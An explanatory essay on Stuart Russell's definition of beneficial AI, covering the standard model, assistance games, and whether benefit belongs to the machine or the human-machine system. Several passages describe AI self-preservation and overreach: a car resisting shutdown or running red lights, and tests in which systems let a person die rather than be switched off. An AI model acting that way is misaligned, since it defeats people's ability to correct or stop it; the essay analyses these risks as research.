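# Defining beneficial AI: provable guarantees and the human-machine system

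## What does it mean to define AI by benefit instead of intelligence?

Beneficial AI is artificial intelligence that can be expected to achieve people's objectives rather than its own. The definition comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who wrote the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, with Peter Norvig. For most of the field's history, researchers have called a machine intelligent if it was good at reaching whatever goal it was given, and have left the choice of goal to others. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Russell called for "a change in the definition of AI itself". He wanted the field to focus on provably beneficial systems, which can be shown mathematically, under stated assumptions, to leave a person no worse off than if the system didn't exist.

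### The standard model

The central term in AI is the agent, which is anything that perceives and acts. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, counts people, robots, corporations, nations and even thermostats as agents. He notes in a footnote to *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that the word does not have its everyday sense of somebody who acts for a client, and his complaint is largely about that omission.

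In his interview with Piper (2019), *AI could be a disaster for humanity*, Russell uses the example of a self-driving car whose passenger has a flight to catch. The car is the agent. It perceives the road through its cameras and acts through the steering and the brakes. It needs an objective, or reward function, which is a rule that assigns a number to each outcome or step according to how good it is for the person concerned. A simple objective would subtract one point for every minute on the road, so the total for a trip would be minus the number of minutes it takes.

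Traffic is unpredictable, so the car's software has to compare expected values, which are averages over the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the motorway takes 30 minutes nine times out of ten and 90 minutes the tenth time, while the back roads always take 40. The expected time by motorway is 36 minutes, so a car that minimises expected time takes the motorway. But suppose the passenger will miss the flight if the drive takes more than 45 minutes. An objective that scores one for catching the flight and zero for missing it gives the motorway an expected value of 0.9 and the back roads 1, so the car should take the back roads. Changing the objective reverses the choice, even though the roads and probabilities are the same.

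This way of thinking about rational action is much older than computers. Russell traces it to Aristotle, who held that people deliberate about means and take the end as settled. Antoine Arnauld added expected value in the seventeenth century, and in the eighteenth Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with utility, an internal measure of how much an outcome is worth to someone. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory axioms. If an agent's preferences meet certain conditions (for instance, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C), the agent can be described as maximising expected utility.

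The founders of AI applied this account of rationality to machines. Russell calls the result the standard model, in which people supply a fixed, known objective and the machine optimises it. A route planner receives a destination and a penalty for each stretch of road, and finds the route with the lowest total penalty. A reinforcement learning system receives a reward function and a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, and learns by trial and error which behaviour produces the most reward. Control theorists, statisticians and economists build on the same scheme. Russell acknowledges its successes, which include the programs that beat the world champions at chess and Go.

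### Three definitions

Russell's case for a change rests on a comparison that he set out in Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us*. Slightly reworded, it runs:

- Humans are intelligent to the extent that we can expect our actions to achieve our objectives.
- Machines are intelligent to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve their objectives.
- Machines are beneficial to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve our objectives.

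AI researchers applied the definition of human intelligence to machines, which Russell considers a mistake. The definition suits people because they have a right to pursue their own objectives, but he argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that machines have no such right. His definition of a beneficial machine therefore changes only whose objectives count, replacing the machine's with people's. The machine must still be competent, so a car that cannot find the airport is not beneficial. It is also still judged by the results that could be expected when it acted. If the car takes the back roads for good reasons and a fallen tree blocks them, the passenger misses the flight, but the car was still beneficial in this sense because it made a good choice on the evidence available.

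The phrase "their objectives" is complicated by the fact that machines get their objectives from people. The car's designers or its passenger gave it the goal of saving minutes, so in one sense the objective was a human one all along. The two definitions disagree about a machine only when the objective people wrote down differs from the one they actually have. Russell accepts this and treats the standard model as a special case that holds whenever people can specify the relevant objectives completely and correctly. They can do this for a game of chess, but it is harder for a trip to the airport, because the passenger wants many things besides arriving.

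### Why Russell thinks the standard model fails

The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised this worry in the journal *Science* in 1960, before Russell's proposal. He warned that anyone using a machine whose operation people cannot effectively interfere with had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Russell usually pairs the warning with the legend of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched should turn to gold. His wish was granted, but his food, drink and family turned to gold too, and he starved.

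Russell draws two claims from these stories, one about people and one about machines. The first is that people can seldom state an objective in full. Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford University, gave everyday evidence for this in Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That’s a Problem* (2020). When people are asked what they want from an autonomous car, she said, they answer that it should avoid collisions. Yet a car built around safety alone goes too slowly and brakes so often that its passengers feel sick. Sadigh had often been stuck in San Francisco behind a self-driving car that had stopped to avoid an object such as a plastic bag blowing in the wind.

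When Piper asked Russell about adding the missing items to the list, he answered that people have been writing tax law for 6,000 years and companies still find ways round it. In a note to the 2017 essay, he added that people know their own objectives only in the sense that they act as if they knew them, just as they can tell "cat" from "cut" without being able to write down the acoustic rule that separates the two sounds. If that is right, even a patient and honest author cannot write a complete list.

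The claim about machines is that an omission from the objective does more harm when the machine is more capable. Wiener had already noticed that a badly chosen purpose did little harm while machines were weak, because people could reset the machine and try again. If the car that loses a point for every minute can only steer and brake, the worst result is probably a fast and unpleasant ride. A more capable car with the same objective might also save minutes by running red lights where there is no camera, sending false traffic reports to clear other drivers off the motorway, or ignoring a request to stop. The objective penalises none of this. Russell gives examples on a larger scale, such as a system told to restore the atmosphere's carbon dioxide to historical levels, which could do so most easily by removing the people who produce it.

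A machine with a fixed objective may have a reason to stop people from switching it off, which makes switching it off a less reliable remedy. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that an agent with almost any goal will tend to preserve itself, even if it has no survival instinct. The car cannot reach the airport if somebody cuts its power, so if it is capable enough to recognize this, its fixed objective gives it a reason to keep the power on.

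The standard model leads to disaster only if an objective leaves out something important, the machine can exploit the gap, and people cannot step in to correct it. The evidence for incomplete objectives is strong and familiar. Russell's favourite real example of the harm caused by pursuing one at scale is social media, where he says that algorithms built to maximise clicks learn to change users so that their clicks become easier to predict. He is not consistent about how much damage this has done. In Science Focus he stated as fact that such algorithms have moved the views of hundreds of millions of people towards extremes, but in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* he wrote only that the effect may be contributing to polarisation. The weaker claim is safer to rely on, and his general argument does not need the stronger one.

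### Three principles for a new model

If people cannot write the objective down, a machine that is to serve it has to work without a finished copy. Russell proposed three principles for the people who design such machines. The version in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which he repeats in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, comes to this:

1. The machine's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human preferences.
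2. At the start the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

Under the first principle, the machine's objective is always the person's good, and the machine learns what that good consists of. It does not adopt the person's desires as its own. For example, a car that learns that its passenger wants to be at the airport should not start wanting to be there itself.

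The machine's uncertainty is expressed as a prior, the set of probabilities it assigns to a person's possible objectives before observing that person. Suppose a passenger is either in a hurry or prone to carsickness, and the car's prior gives each a probability of one half. A fast drive is worth 10 to the hurried passenger and −6 to the carsick one. A gentle drive is worth 2 to the hurried passenger and 6 to the carsick one. The expected value is 2 for driving fast and 4 for driving gently, so based on the prior alone, the car should drive gently.

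So far the uncertain car behaves no differently from a standard-model car with a single averaged objective, which would also drive gently. Russell grants that such averaging is legitimate as long as no further evidence about the objective can arrive. But passengers provide evidence all the time. This one gets in, looks at the clock and says that the gate closes in fifty minutes, so the car can revise its probabilities and drive fast. If every passenger's behaviour revealed which type he or she was, the car would earn 10 half the time and 6 the other half, an average of 8 instead of 4. Russell says the main difference between the old model and the new is that people give the machine information about their preferences while it is running. He and his colleagues made the idea precise as an assistance game, in which the machine's payoff is the same as the person's, but the machine does not know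 at the start what that payoff is.

The 2017 version of the principles refers to "human values", while the later one refers to "human preferences". In ordinary English, a person's values are what they hold to be important or right, which would hardly include a preference for window seats. The mathematics barely changed, however, because the machine's payoff in 2017 was already the person's actual reward, whatever that covered. In 2022 Russell described the preferences as being among "lotteries over complete futures", where a lottery is a set of possible futures with a probability for each. On that reading, preferences include everything a person cares about, including other people and events far in the future. The 2017 version also said that the machine has no purpose of its own and no innate desire to protect itself, and that it may never become completely certain what people value. The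 later list omits both remarks.

### How the proposal developed

*AI and Uncertainty*, a magazine article, traces the idea to the Paris Metro in the winter of 2014. Russell was on his way to a choir rehearsal, listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*, when it struck him that AI should support human experiences of that kind. *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI* (Krakovna, 2015) reports that by June 2015 he had given a public lecture in Cambridge that treated "value alignment", the matching of a machine's objectives to people's, as a research problem. The 2017 essay turned the idea into a proposal about the whole field. *Human Compatible* developed it at book length in 2019, and the 2022 essay restated it with more emphasis on the relationship between person and machine.

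In his lecture slides *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell contrasted the first three editions of his textbook, in which the designer gives the machine its objective, with the fourth, in which the objective is a hidden variable that the machine has to infer. Another slide gives the ambition as "It isn't 'AI safety,' it's AI". Russell later said in *TI pioneer*, an interview with the Estonian public broadcaster ERR, that when he wrote the first edition he had failed to notice the flaw in the old approach, the standard model, although the book already contained examples of it. He gave the interview more than five years after the fourth edition came out.

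Russell's statements in 2026 leave the definition unchanged. At a summit in New Delhi, he again described intelligence as, roughly, success in furthering one's own interest, and said the danger comes from competence combined with misaligned interests, according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026). However, he has given up the term "alignment." In October 2026, after OpenAI decided not to release a model it had planned to call GPT-6.1 Astra, he told The Information, in *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, that he regretted introducing the term in 2014. These details come from a Ukrainian summary, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026). The term had led people to believe that the only solution was a machine that knows exactly what they want, which he considers unattainable. This is a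 smaller change in his position than it may seem, since he had written in 2017 that the machine might never reach certainty.

Russell's practical demands have become narrower than his definition. In September 2026 he compared AI systems to aeroplanes and told NDTV, in *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, that developers should have to show that their systems have the necessary safety properties before releasing them. A system could pass such a test and still do its users little good. He told Sinha, in *‘AI was trained to imitate humans. It has learnt the survival instinct’*, that it is very hard to say exactly what counts as safe, and suggested starting with plainly unacceptable conduct, such as uncontrolled self-replication or breaking into other computers.

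The same interview contains what may be the largest shift in Russell's thinking, about where bad objectives come from. In 2022 he wrote that people would insert the dangerous objectives themselves, and that nobody needed to imagine machines generating their own. He now says that systems trained to imitate human text and behaviour are picking up human-like objectives, including survival, and pursuing them for themselves. He cites laboratory tests in which systems chose to let a person die rather than be switched off, though a choice in a test scenario is uncertain evidence of a lasting objective. If he is right, a machine can fall short of his definition of benefit even when nobody has written down a wrong objective, and more careful specification would not prevent this.

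## Is benefit a property of the machine or of the person and machine together?

Russell calls a machine beneficial much as people call a medicine beneficial, and whether a medicine does good depends partly on who takes it. The same penicillin tablets that cure one patient's infection can kill another patient who is allergic to them. If AI systems are similar, designers can build only part of the benefit into the machine, and an inspector who looks only at the machine will miss the rest.

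There are three main views about what benefit is a property of. On the intrinsic view, it is a property of the machine alone, like weight or storage capacity. On the relational view, it holds between a machine and a particular person, so the same machine can benefit one person and harm another. On the system view, it is a property of the whole human-machine system, which includes the machine, its users, the interface between them and the working practices around them. A simple way to test these views is to change only something other than the machine and see whether the benefit changes.

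### Testing the views on a car

In the earlier self-driving car example, the passenger was either hurried (a fast drive was worth 10 and a gentle one 2) or carsick (−6 and 6). Suppose that without the car, either passenger would take an ordinary taxi, worth 3 to each. The taxi is the no-assistance baseline, so the car's benefit is the value of the ride minus 3. These numbers are invented to illustrate how the views differ.

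| The car | Benefit to the hurried passenger | Benefit to the carsick passenger |
|---|---|---|
| Always drives fast | +7 | −9 |
| Always drives gently | −1 | +3 |
| Learns which passenger it has | +7 | +3 |
| Could learn, but the information never arrives | −1 | +3 |

A car that always drives fast is very good for one of two passengers and very bad for the other. The car is the same on both trips, so the view that benefit is a property of the machine alone is wrong about this car. A car that learns which passenger it has does better. The amount of benefit still depends on the passenger, but both gain, so it's reasonable to call the car beneficial without naming either one. That description is shorthand for saying that the car benefits every passenger in the group.

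For the last row, suppose the hurried passenger's employer books the learning car through a travel desk, whose form has a box for the address but none for the flight. The passenger assumes that the desk passed on her flight time, so she doesn't mention it. The car has only its prior to go on and drives gently, which leaves her worse off than if she had taken the taxi. The car and the passenger are the same as in the row above, so the worse outcome comes from the booking form, which the system view includes and the relational view leaves out.

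### Russell's binary notion

In logic, a unary predicate describes one thing ("is heavy") and a binary predicate relates two ("is heavier than"). In his 2022 essay, Russell used these terms to describe the change he wanted in AI, from the field's unary notion of intelligence, the optimisation of a given objective, to "a binary notion of machines that are provably beneficial for humans". He had already used the label in a book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence: A Binary Approach*. An engineer can judge a standard-model machine by comparing its behaviour with the objective inside it. Under Russell's model, the objective is in the person, so nobody can judge the machine without referring to that person.

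This is a version of the relational view, but Russell is still defining a kind of machine, and people come into the definition as those the machine is good for. He says in the same essay that AI is mainly concerned with designing "the internals of the agent", the mapping from what a machine perceives to what it does. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he compares the new model with the principal–agent problem in economics, in which an employer has to give an employee reasons to act in the employer's interest. A robot has no interests of its own, he writes, and people build it to benefit somebody else. The engineer chooses how the robot behaves but has to accept the person as he or she is.

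The same robot may benefit its owner less if the owner never explains anything to it. In 2017, Russell imagined a household robot learning about coffee. If its owner simply makes coffee as efficiently as possible while the robot watches, the robot may learn slowly. It would be better for the owner to explain the steps, show the robot where the spare coffee is, and tell it what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate too long. The robot might also ask what the button with the steam symbol does. Solving an assistance game therefore means looking for a good pair of strategies, one for the person and one for the machine.

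Russell also recognised the need for something like the system view. In the 2022 essay, he wrote that success should be measured by the real-world consequences of deploying a system, not by the accuracy of its predictions and decisions. He called for a "theory of sociotechnical embedding", which would do for AI what city planning does for architecture and civil engineering, where a sound building can still cause trouble if it stands in the wrong place. Without such a theory, he said, only the market would sort good arrangements from bad ones, and he doubted that it would succeed. He then turned to general-purpose AI without developing the theory. His binary notion covers the car and its passenger, but the travel desk would fall under the theory he said was missing.

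### Safety as a property of the whole system

Safety engineers have faced a similar question. Nancy Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, separates reliability from safety. Reliability is the probability that something behaves as specified over time and under given conditions, and an engineer can measure it for a single valve on a test bench. Safety is the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses, and nobody can tell whether a valve is safe without knowing what plant it is in. Leveson calls safety an emergent property because it arises from the way the parts interact. In her example, a gun is equally reliable when fired in an empty desert and in a crowded shopping mall, but it is safe only in the desert.

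The loss of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, shows how many parts of a human-machine system can contribute to an accident. The assistant boatswain, who normally closed the bow doors, was asleep when the ship left. The first officer, who was supposed to check the doors, had gone back to the wheelhouse early to keep to the schedule, as officers commonly did. The captain could not see the doors from the wheelhouse, which had no indicator light to show their position. The ship was also off her normal route, and the loading ramp at Zeebrugge could not reach her upper car deck at high spring tide, so the crew had filled the forward ballast tanks to lower the bow. Water came in through the open doors and spread across a car deck with no dividers, and 193 people died. A few years earlier, a sister ship had made the same crossing with her bow doors open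 and arrived without incident.

Leveson concludes that the people responsible for the ship, the harbour and the timetable each made reasonable decisions given the information they had, but didn't see how those decisions would combine. An inspector who had checked each part against its own specification might have found little wrong.

Safety is narrower than benefit, since a car that never leaves the garage causes no accidents but helps nobody. Leveson's argument applies even more strongly to benefit, because benefit is the difference between how a person does with the machine and how they would do without it, and both depend on the surroundings. If a friend offers to drive a passenger to the airport for free, the car's benefit to that passenger falls, even though the ride it provides is the same.

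In a footnote, Leveson writes that the safety of a component is "undefined except in a specific environment". This is a little too strong if it means that nothing general can be true of a component. If a component would be judged the same way in every environment, it does no harm to treat that judgment as a property of the component. For example, a valve that shatters at the lowest pressure found in any plant is a bad valve in all of them.

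Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, applied this way of thinking to language models. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to look at a document, as many honest office emails do. The harmful content is in the attachment, which the model has no access to. To guarantee that it never wrote a phishing email, a model would have to refuse to write any emails.

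They allow a few exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. They originally included intimate images made without consent, but removed them after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person pictured has consented. The removal follows from the fixed-machine test, because the same model could produce the same picture for someone who had permission and for someone who didn't.

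The essay is mainly about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that their argument is weaker for accidents and some other failures. They accept that it makes sense to study the model when the problem is wrong legal or medical advice. The phishing example depends on a model that does only one small part of the job. They also discuss systems that could carry out a whole attack, from scanning social media profiles to taking over an account and concealing the traces. Such a system would have most of the context that a model writing only the email lacks, so it would be more reasonable to expect its designers to make it stop. How much of the problem lies outside the machine therefore depends on how much of the task people have handed to it.

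Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or setting around it, and he objected to ruling out any of these in general. This is right, but where to intervene is a slightly different question from what benefit depends on. A property can depend on the whole system even when the best place to improve it is the machine. For example, whether penicillin harms a patient depends on the patient, yet a chemist might still prevent the harm by altering the drug.

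### Users who adapt to the machine

The car example treats the two passengers as fixed types, but people change how they act once they have used a system for a while. In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 400 papers and criticised much of the field for treating alignment as a static, one-way process in which developers fit a machine to people. They proposed studying two processes together, "aligning AI to humans", which is the familiar work of training and steering systems to do what people want, and "aligning humans to AI", which is how people adjust their thinking and behaviour.

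Shen and colleagues use the second phrase to include helping people to understand and criticise AI systems, though it sounds as if people should give way to machines. Shen and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction Alignment*, a workshop proposal, also wanted people to engage critically with AI while it adapts to them. *SPEAR* (2026), a set of five principles for interaction between people and AI agents, gives a more exact aim, which is that people's expectations of a system and their reliance on it should match what it can actually do. A user who comes to expect a system to remember his preferences, when it can't do so reliably, has adapted badly, and the passenger who thought the car had her flight time made the same kind of mistake. By this standard, more trust and less checking are not improvements in themselves.

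*OptAgent* (2026) describes AI agents that help run buildings by planning tasks and calling software tools. In its benchmark, the agents' reliability depended strongly on how users worded their requests. Vague requests, or requests with several goals at once, could cause errors in early planning that carried through to later steps. This comes close to the fixed-machine test, since the wording can change the result without any change to the agent. But the effect was larger with small local models and limited computing power, so tolerance of badly worded requests is a property of the machine, even though it shows only when someone uses the machine. A designer can make a machine depend less on its user's skill, for example by having it ask for missing information.

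*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that tests of a model alone cannot establish whether it will be aligned in use. That also depends on the workflow, including who is accountable and who has to notice and correct misunderstandings. Two offices could use identical models and get very different results if only one has a clerk with time to check every draft. The paper also counts it as a failure when a system loses track of facts about its user over a long interaction. That failure may appear only in use, but much of the remedy is in the machine, so evidence about the whole system can still reveal a fault in one part of it.

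Users may also change their minds about what counted as help. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) found that people reinterpret and sometimes rebuild their preferences as they see the results of decisions they made with AI support. It recommends recording a user's first judgement in context and returning to it later. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (2026) similarly proposes looking at a whole interaction, during which the person's and the model's behaviour both change. If these proposals are right, a single rating at the moment of use may not measure benefit correctly.

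The evidence that mutual adaptation makes people better off is weaker. *Co-Alignment* (2025) reports a 46% improvement in the joint performance of humans and AI, which it calls synergy, and 23% more robustness in unfamiliar situations. It capped how far behaviour could shift during the collaboration. However, the tests used surrogates instead of people and limited communication to discrete signals. The percentages are therefore not yet evidence about human users, and the paper calls for validation with human subjects.

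Few other studies examine how people and AI adapt to each other. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reviewed 50 works and found that in 23 of them neither the person nor the AI adapted, because each was a single session. The AI adapted to the person in 8, the person adapted to the AI in 12, and both adapted in only 7. Good evidence shows that benefit depends on the user, but researchers know much less about what happens when user and machine keep changing each other.

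### The case for judging the machine

Even if benefit belongs to the whole system, there are practical reasons to ask whether a machine is beneficial. Designers can change the machine, but they can't control whether its user is tired, careless or in a hurry. A regulator that has to approve a product before release has no record of its ordinary use to examine. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell calls for researchers to agree on design templates for provably beneficial systems so that policy makers have concrete guidance on what to regulate. An inspector can compare a machine with a template before anybody has used the machine.

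Responsibility is another reason to keep standards for the machine itself. When every part of a system contributes to the result, every party can blame another. A company could say that its agent failed because the customer worded the request badly, and sometimes that would be true. A duty that applies to the machine, such as a duty to make it ask when a request is unclear, is harder to pass on. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people believe in model-level safety partly because it would make liability so simple. That convenience explains why people are reluctant to give up machine-level standards altogether, though it isn't evidence that the belief is true.

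The machine is the part of the system that designers and regulators control best, but they can also influence other parts. Designers write the instructions, choose the default settings and decide whom to sell to, and a company that hosts its own model can monitor how people use it. Regulators can set requirements for users too, as governments do when they license pilots as well as aircraft.

The system view leads some people to the more optimistic conclusion that good teamwork could make up for a machine's faults. Teams can do things that no single member could, and the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* describes a long history of research on teams of people, and of people with automated systems, in fields such as medicine, manufacturing and the armed forces. But in 2017 Russell rejected the suggestion that collaborative human-AI teams would remove the risk from superintelligent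 machines: "Value misalignment precludes teamwork". Proposing a team, he said, assumes that somebody has already solved the problem of making the machine's values fit people's.

He is right that teamwork can't replace work on the machine. A car designed only to minimize travel time will give no weight to a carsick passenger's request to slow down, even if a better microphone picks it up more clearly. If the car is capable enough, knowing more about the passenger might even help it get around her objections.

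Russell's sentence is too strong as a general statement about teams, though. People with different aims work together every day under contracts and supervision, as employers and employees do. These arrangements depend on each side being able to check the other and walk away. They would work much less well with the superintelligent machines Russell had in mind, so his reply is stronger for those machines than for a present-day office assistant.

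Shared aims also don't guarantee good teamwork. The crew of the *Herald* presumably all wanted the ship to reach Dover, but they lacked an indicator light and a routine that would have caught a missed task. Researchers call a machine intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its user wants, and such a machine can fail its user for equally ordinary reasons.

### Conditional ratings

A possible compromise is to rate a machine as beneficial for certain users in certain conditions. Bridges have ratings like this. A ten-tonne limit describes the bridge even when the road is empty, but whether a particular crossing is safe also depends on the lorry's weight.

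The idea is easy to write down. Let *V*₁(*m*, *u*, *c*) be how well user *u* can expect to do with machine *m* in conditions *c*, and let *V*₀(*u*, *c*) be how well the same user would do without it. The benefit is

*B*(*m*, *u*, *c*) = *V*₁(*m*, *u*, *c*) − *V*₀(*u*, *c*).

On the intrinsic view, *B* depends on *m* alone. On the relational view, it depends on *m* and *u*, and on the system view it depends on all three. A conditional rating applies to a specified group of users and range of conditions, and it means that *B* is at least zero for every user in the group under every condition in the range. Once the group and range are fixed, whether the rating is correct depends only on the machine, so a regulator can ask for evidence before release. The learning car would earn a rating for both kinds of passenger, provided that it receives the flight time.

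The rating has to specify whether the benefit is guaranteed for each user or only on average. When the flight time never reaches the machine, the hurried passenger loses 1 and the carsick passenger gains 3. If the two are equally common, the average is still a gain of 1, even though a hurried passenger may miss her flight.

Russell's mathematical claims already have this conditional form. In 2017, he wrote that some simple designs are provably beneficial under assumptions that are "reasonable (if not strictly true)", and that in some cases the person can expect to do better with the robot available regardless of what that person's actual reward function is. This claim covers people with any preferences, but it doesn't follow that it holds however those people behave, or in every workplace where somebody might install the robot.

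A rating gives people information about a machine without improving it. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* compared two identical metal rods for use in a car, one that meets a safety standard and one that has no standard to meet. The car is equally safe with either rod, but it would be foolish to use the one without a standard. A conditional rating is similarly useful because it gives a buyer a reason to rely on the machine.

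The comparison with bridges also shows where such ratings could fail. A lorry driver can find out what the lorry weighs, but a user who words requests vaguely may not realise that the system was not tested on users like him. A criminal who understands the conditions will ignore them. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to stop phishing with email scanners and lists of blocked addresses, which work whether or not the sender cooperates.

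Conditions can also change after the rating. The *Herald* was due to be modified later that year to fix the problem with the ramp at Zeebrugge, but it was already sailing there. An AI system may itself cause the change, whereas a bridge doesn't make lorries heavier. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* warns that repeated exposure to AI advice can erode the knowledge that made a person a useful partner for the machine. A rating based on experienced people in their first week with the system might no longer hold for them a year later, so somebody would have to test them again.

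## How can benefit be stated and proved mathematically?

In slides for a January 2017 conference, Russell (2017) stated the theorem he wanted, that a person is provably better off with the robot. He planned to define a formal problem, assume that the robot solves it arbitrarily well, prove the theorem, and then move the theory gradually towards reality. The usual candidate for the formal problem is the assistance game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, gave the definition that later work has mostly followed.

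### The assistance game

The game has two players, a person (H, for human) and a machine (R, for robot). It consists of the following parts:

- *S* is the set of states. A state describes everything relevant about the world at one moment except what the person wants. For the self-driving car, it would include the car's position and the traffic.
- *A*ᴴ and *A*ᴿ are the actions open to the person and to the machine. The passenger can speak or look at the clock, and the car can steer, accelerate and brake.
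- *T* is the transition rule. It gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and what both players do.
- Θ is the set of possible objectives. One of them, θ, is the person's actual objective, and only the person knows which.
- *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ) is the reward, a number for how good a step is for a person whose objective is θ. Both players score the same number.
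- *P*₀ is the prior, which gives a probability to every combination of starting state and objective. Both players know it.
- γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 when it comes one step later and as 8.1 when it comes two steps later.

At the start, a state and an objective are drawn at random from the prior, and the person learns the objective. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions and observe what the other did. The transition rule then produces the next state, while the objective stays the same.

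The machine earns the reward but can't see it. Its choices can depend only on past states and actions. If it could see the reward, it could work out the objective by trying actions at random, while ignoring the person.

A policy is a complete rule for choosing actions, πᴴ for the person and πᴿ for the machine. What the players try to maximise is

*J*(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ᴴₜ, *a*ᴿₜ; θ) ].

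The sum adds the discounted rewards from every step, and E averages over objectives, starting states and chance events, using the probabilities in the prior and the transition rule. *J* takes two policies, so it does not define a value for the machine's policy alone, which expresses the relational view mathematically.

### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a small game. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The machine sees what she made and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

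Suppose the person does what would be best if she were alone and makes two of whichever item she values more. That item is worth ¾ on average, so her two are worth 1.5. When the machine sees two paperclips, it can infer that θ is between ½ and 1, with an average of ¾. It expects 90 paperclips to be worth 67.5, compared with 50 for the mixed batch, so it makes 90 paperclips. Adding her 1.5 gives an average total of 69.

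This goes badly when the person is nearly indifferent. If θ is 0.49, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, and the machine then makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she had made one of each, her own items would have been worth 1.00, and a machine that interpreted this as near-indifference would have made the mixed batch, worth 50. She would have lost 0.02 on her own items and gained 4.1 on the machine's.

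This sacrifice is worthwhile when it raises the total value. If person and machine both make only paperclips, they make 92, worth 92θ. If both make a mixture, the total value is 51 whatever θ is. The two are equal when θ is 51/92, or about 0.554, and by symmetry the threshold on the staples side is 41/92. The person's best policy is therefore to make one of each when θ lies between these thresholds, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give. Integrating over θ gives an average total of 6373/92, or about 69.27. If the machine had known θ from the start, the average would have been about 69.28, so teaching recovers nearly all the value lost through the machine's ignorance.

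The table shows how the same machine performs with different people. In every row, it makes 90 of an item if the person made two of that item, and 50 of each if she made one of each.

| How the person chooses | Her items | Machine's items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 | 1.49 | 67.78 | 69.27 |
| Always her favourite | 1.50 | 67.50 | 69.00 |
| One of each when θ is between ⅓ and ⅔ | 1.44 | 66.67 | 68.11 |
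| At random | 1.00 | 46.67 | 47.67 |
| Always her least favourite | 0.50 | 22.50 | 23.00 |

The third row shows that a person can teach too much by signalling indifference when she has a clear preference. The person in the last row would do almost as well as the others, averaging 68, if the machine interpreted her choices in reverse. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) gives a similar example with two buttons. Pressing the blue button to ask for the red object works if the machine follows the same convention, although most people would find it odd.

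The best pair of policies therefore depends on the two players having settled on a convention before the person learns her objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow a coordinated policy, and they leave the question of how two independent players would reach one to later research.

### Turning two players into one

It is not obvious how to find the best pair in a longer game. The machine has beliefs about the person's objective, the person has beliefs about the machine's beliefs, and so on without end. Planning for teammates who each know something the others don't is very hard in general, and the known algorithms take time that grows doubly exponentially.

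An assistance game is easier because the only private information is the person's objective, θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a problem for a single decision-maker, an imaginary coordinator who sees everything that both players see but doesn't know θ. Because the right action for the person depends on θ, the coordinator gives her a rule with an action for every possible objective, such as "make two paperclips if θ is above 51/92", and she applies it to her own. The coordinator also tells the machine what to do.

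This leaves a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard problem in which one agent acts without seeing the whole state. The hidden state consists of the world state and the objective θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of objectives, and that for any pair of policies in the game, the coordinator has a policy with the same total reward.

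The coordinator doesn't need to remember the whole history. Because the coordinator chose the rule, each action by the person shows which objectives would have produced it, and Bayes' rule turns that into new probabilities:

new probability of θ ∝ old probability of θ × probability of the observed action given θ.

In the office game, if a person who always makes her favourite makes two staples, the machine can rule out every θ above ½, and the remaining values stay equally likely. Past events can affect future rewards only by changing the state of the world or the probabilities of the objectives. If two histories lead to the same state and probabilities, the same plan is best after both. Some optimal pair of plans therefore depends only on the current state and the machine's belief about θ, except that the person's plan also depends on θ itself.

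In the office game, the machine will learn nothing more once the person has finished, so it should then act as though θ were equal to the average of its belief. Russell allows the same averaging when no further evidence can arrive.

### Benefit as a difference

To turn these totals into benefits, subtract the no-assistance baseline *V*₀, which here is the average value the person would get by acting as well as she can alone. The average benefit of a pair of policies is

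*B* = *J*(πᴴ, πᴿ) − *V*₀.

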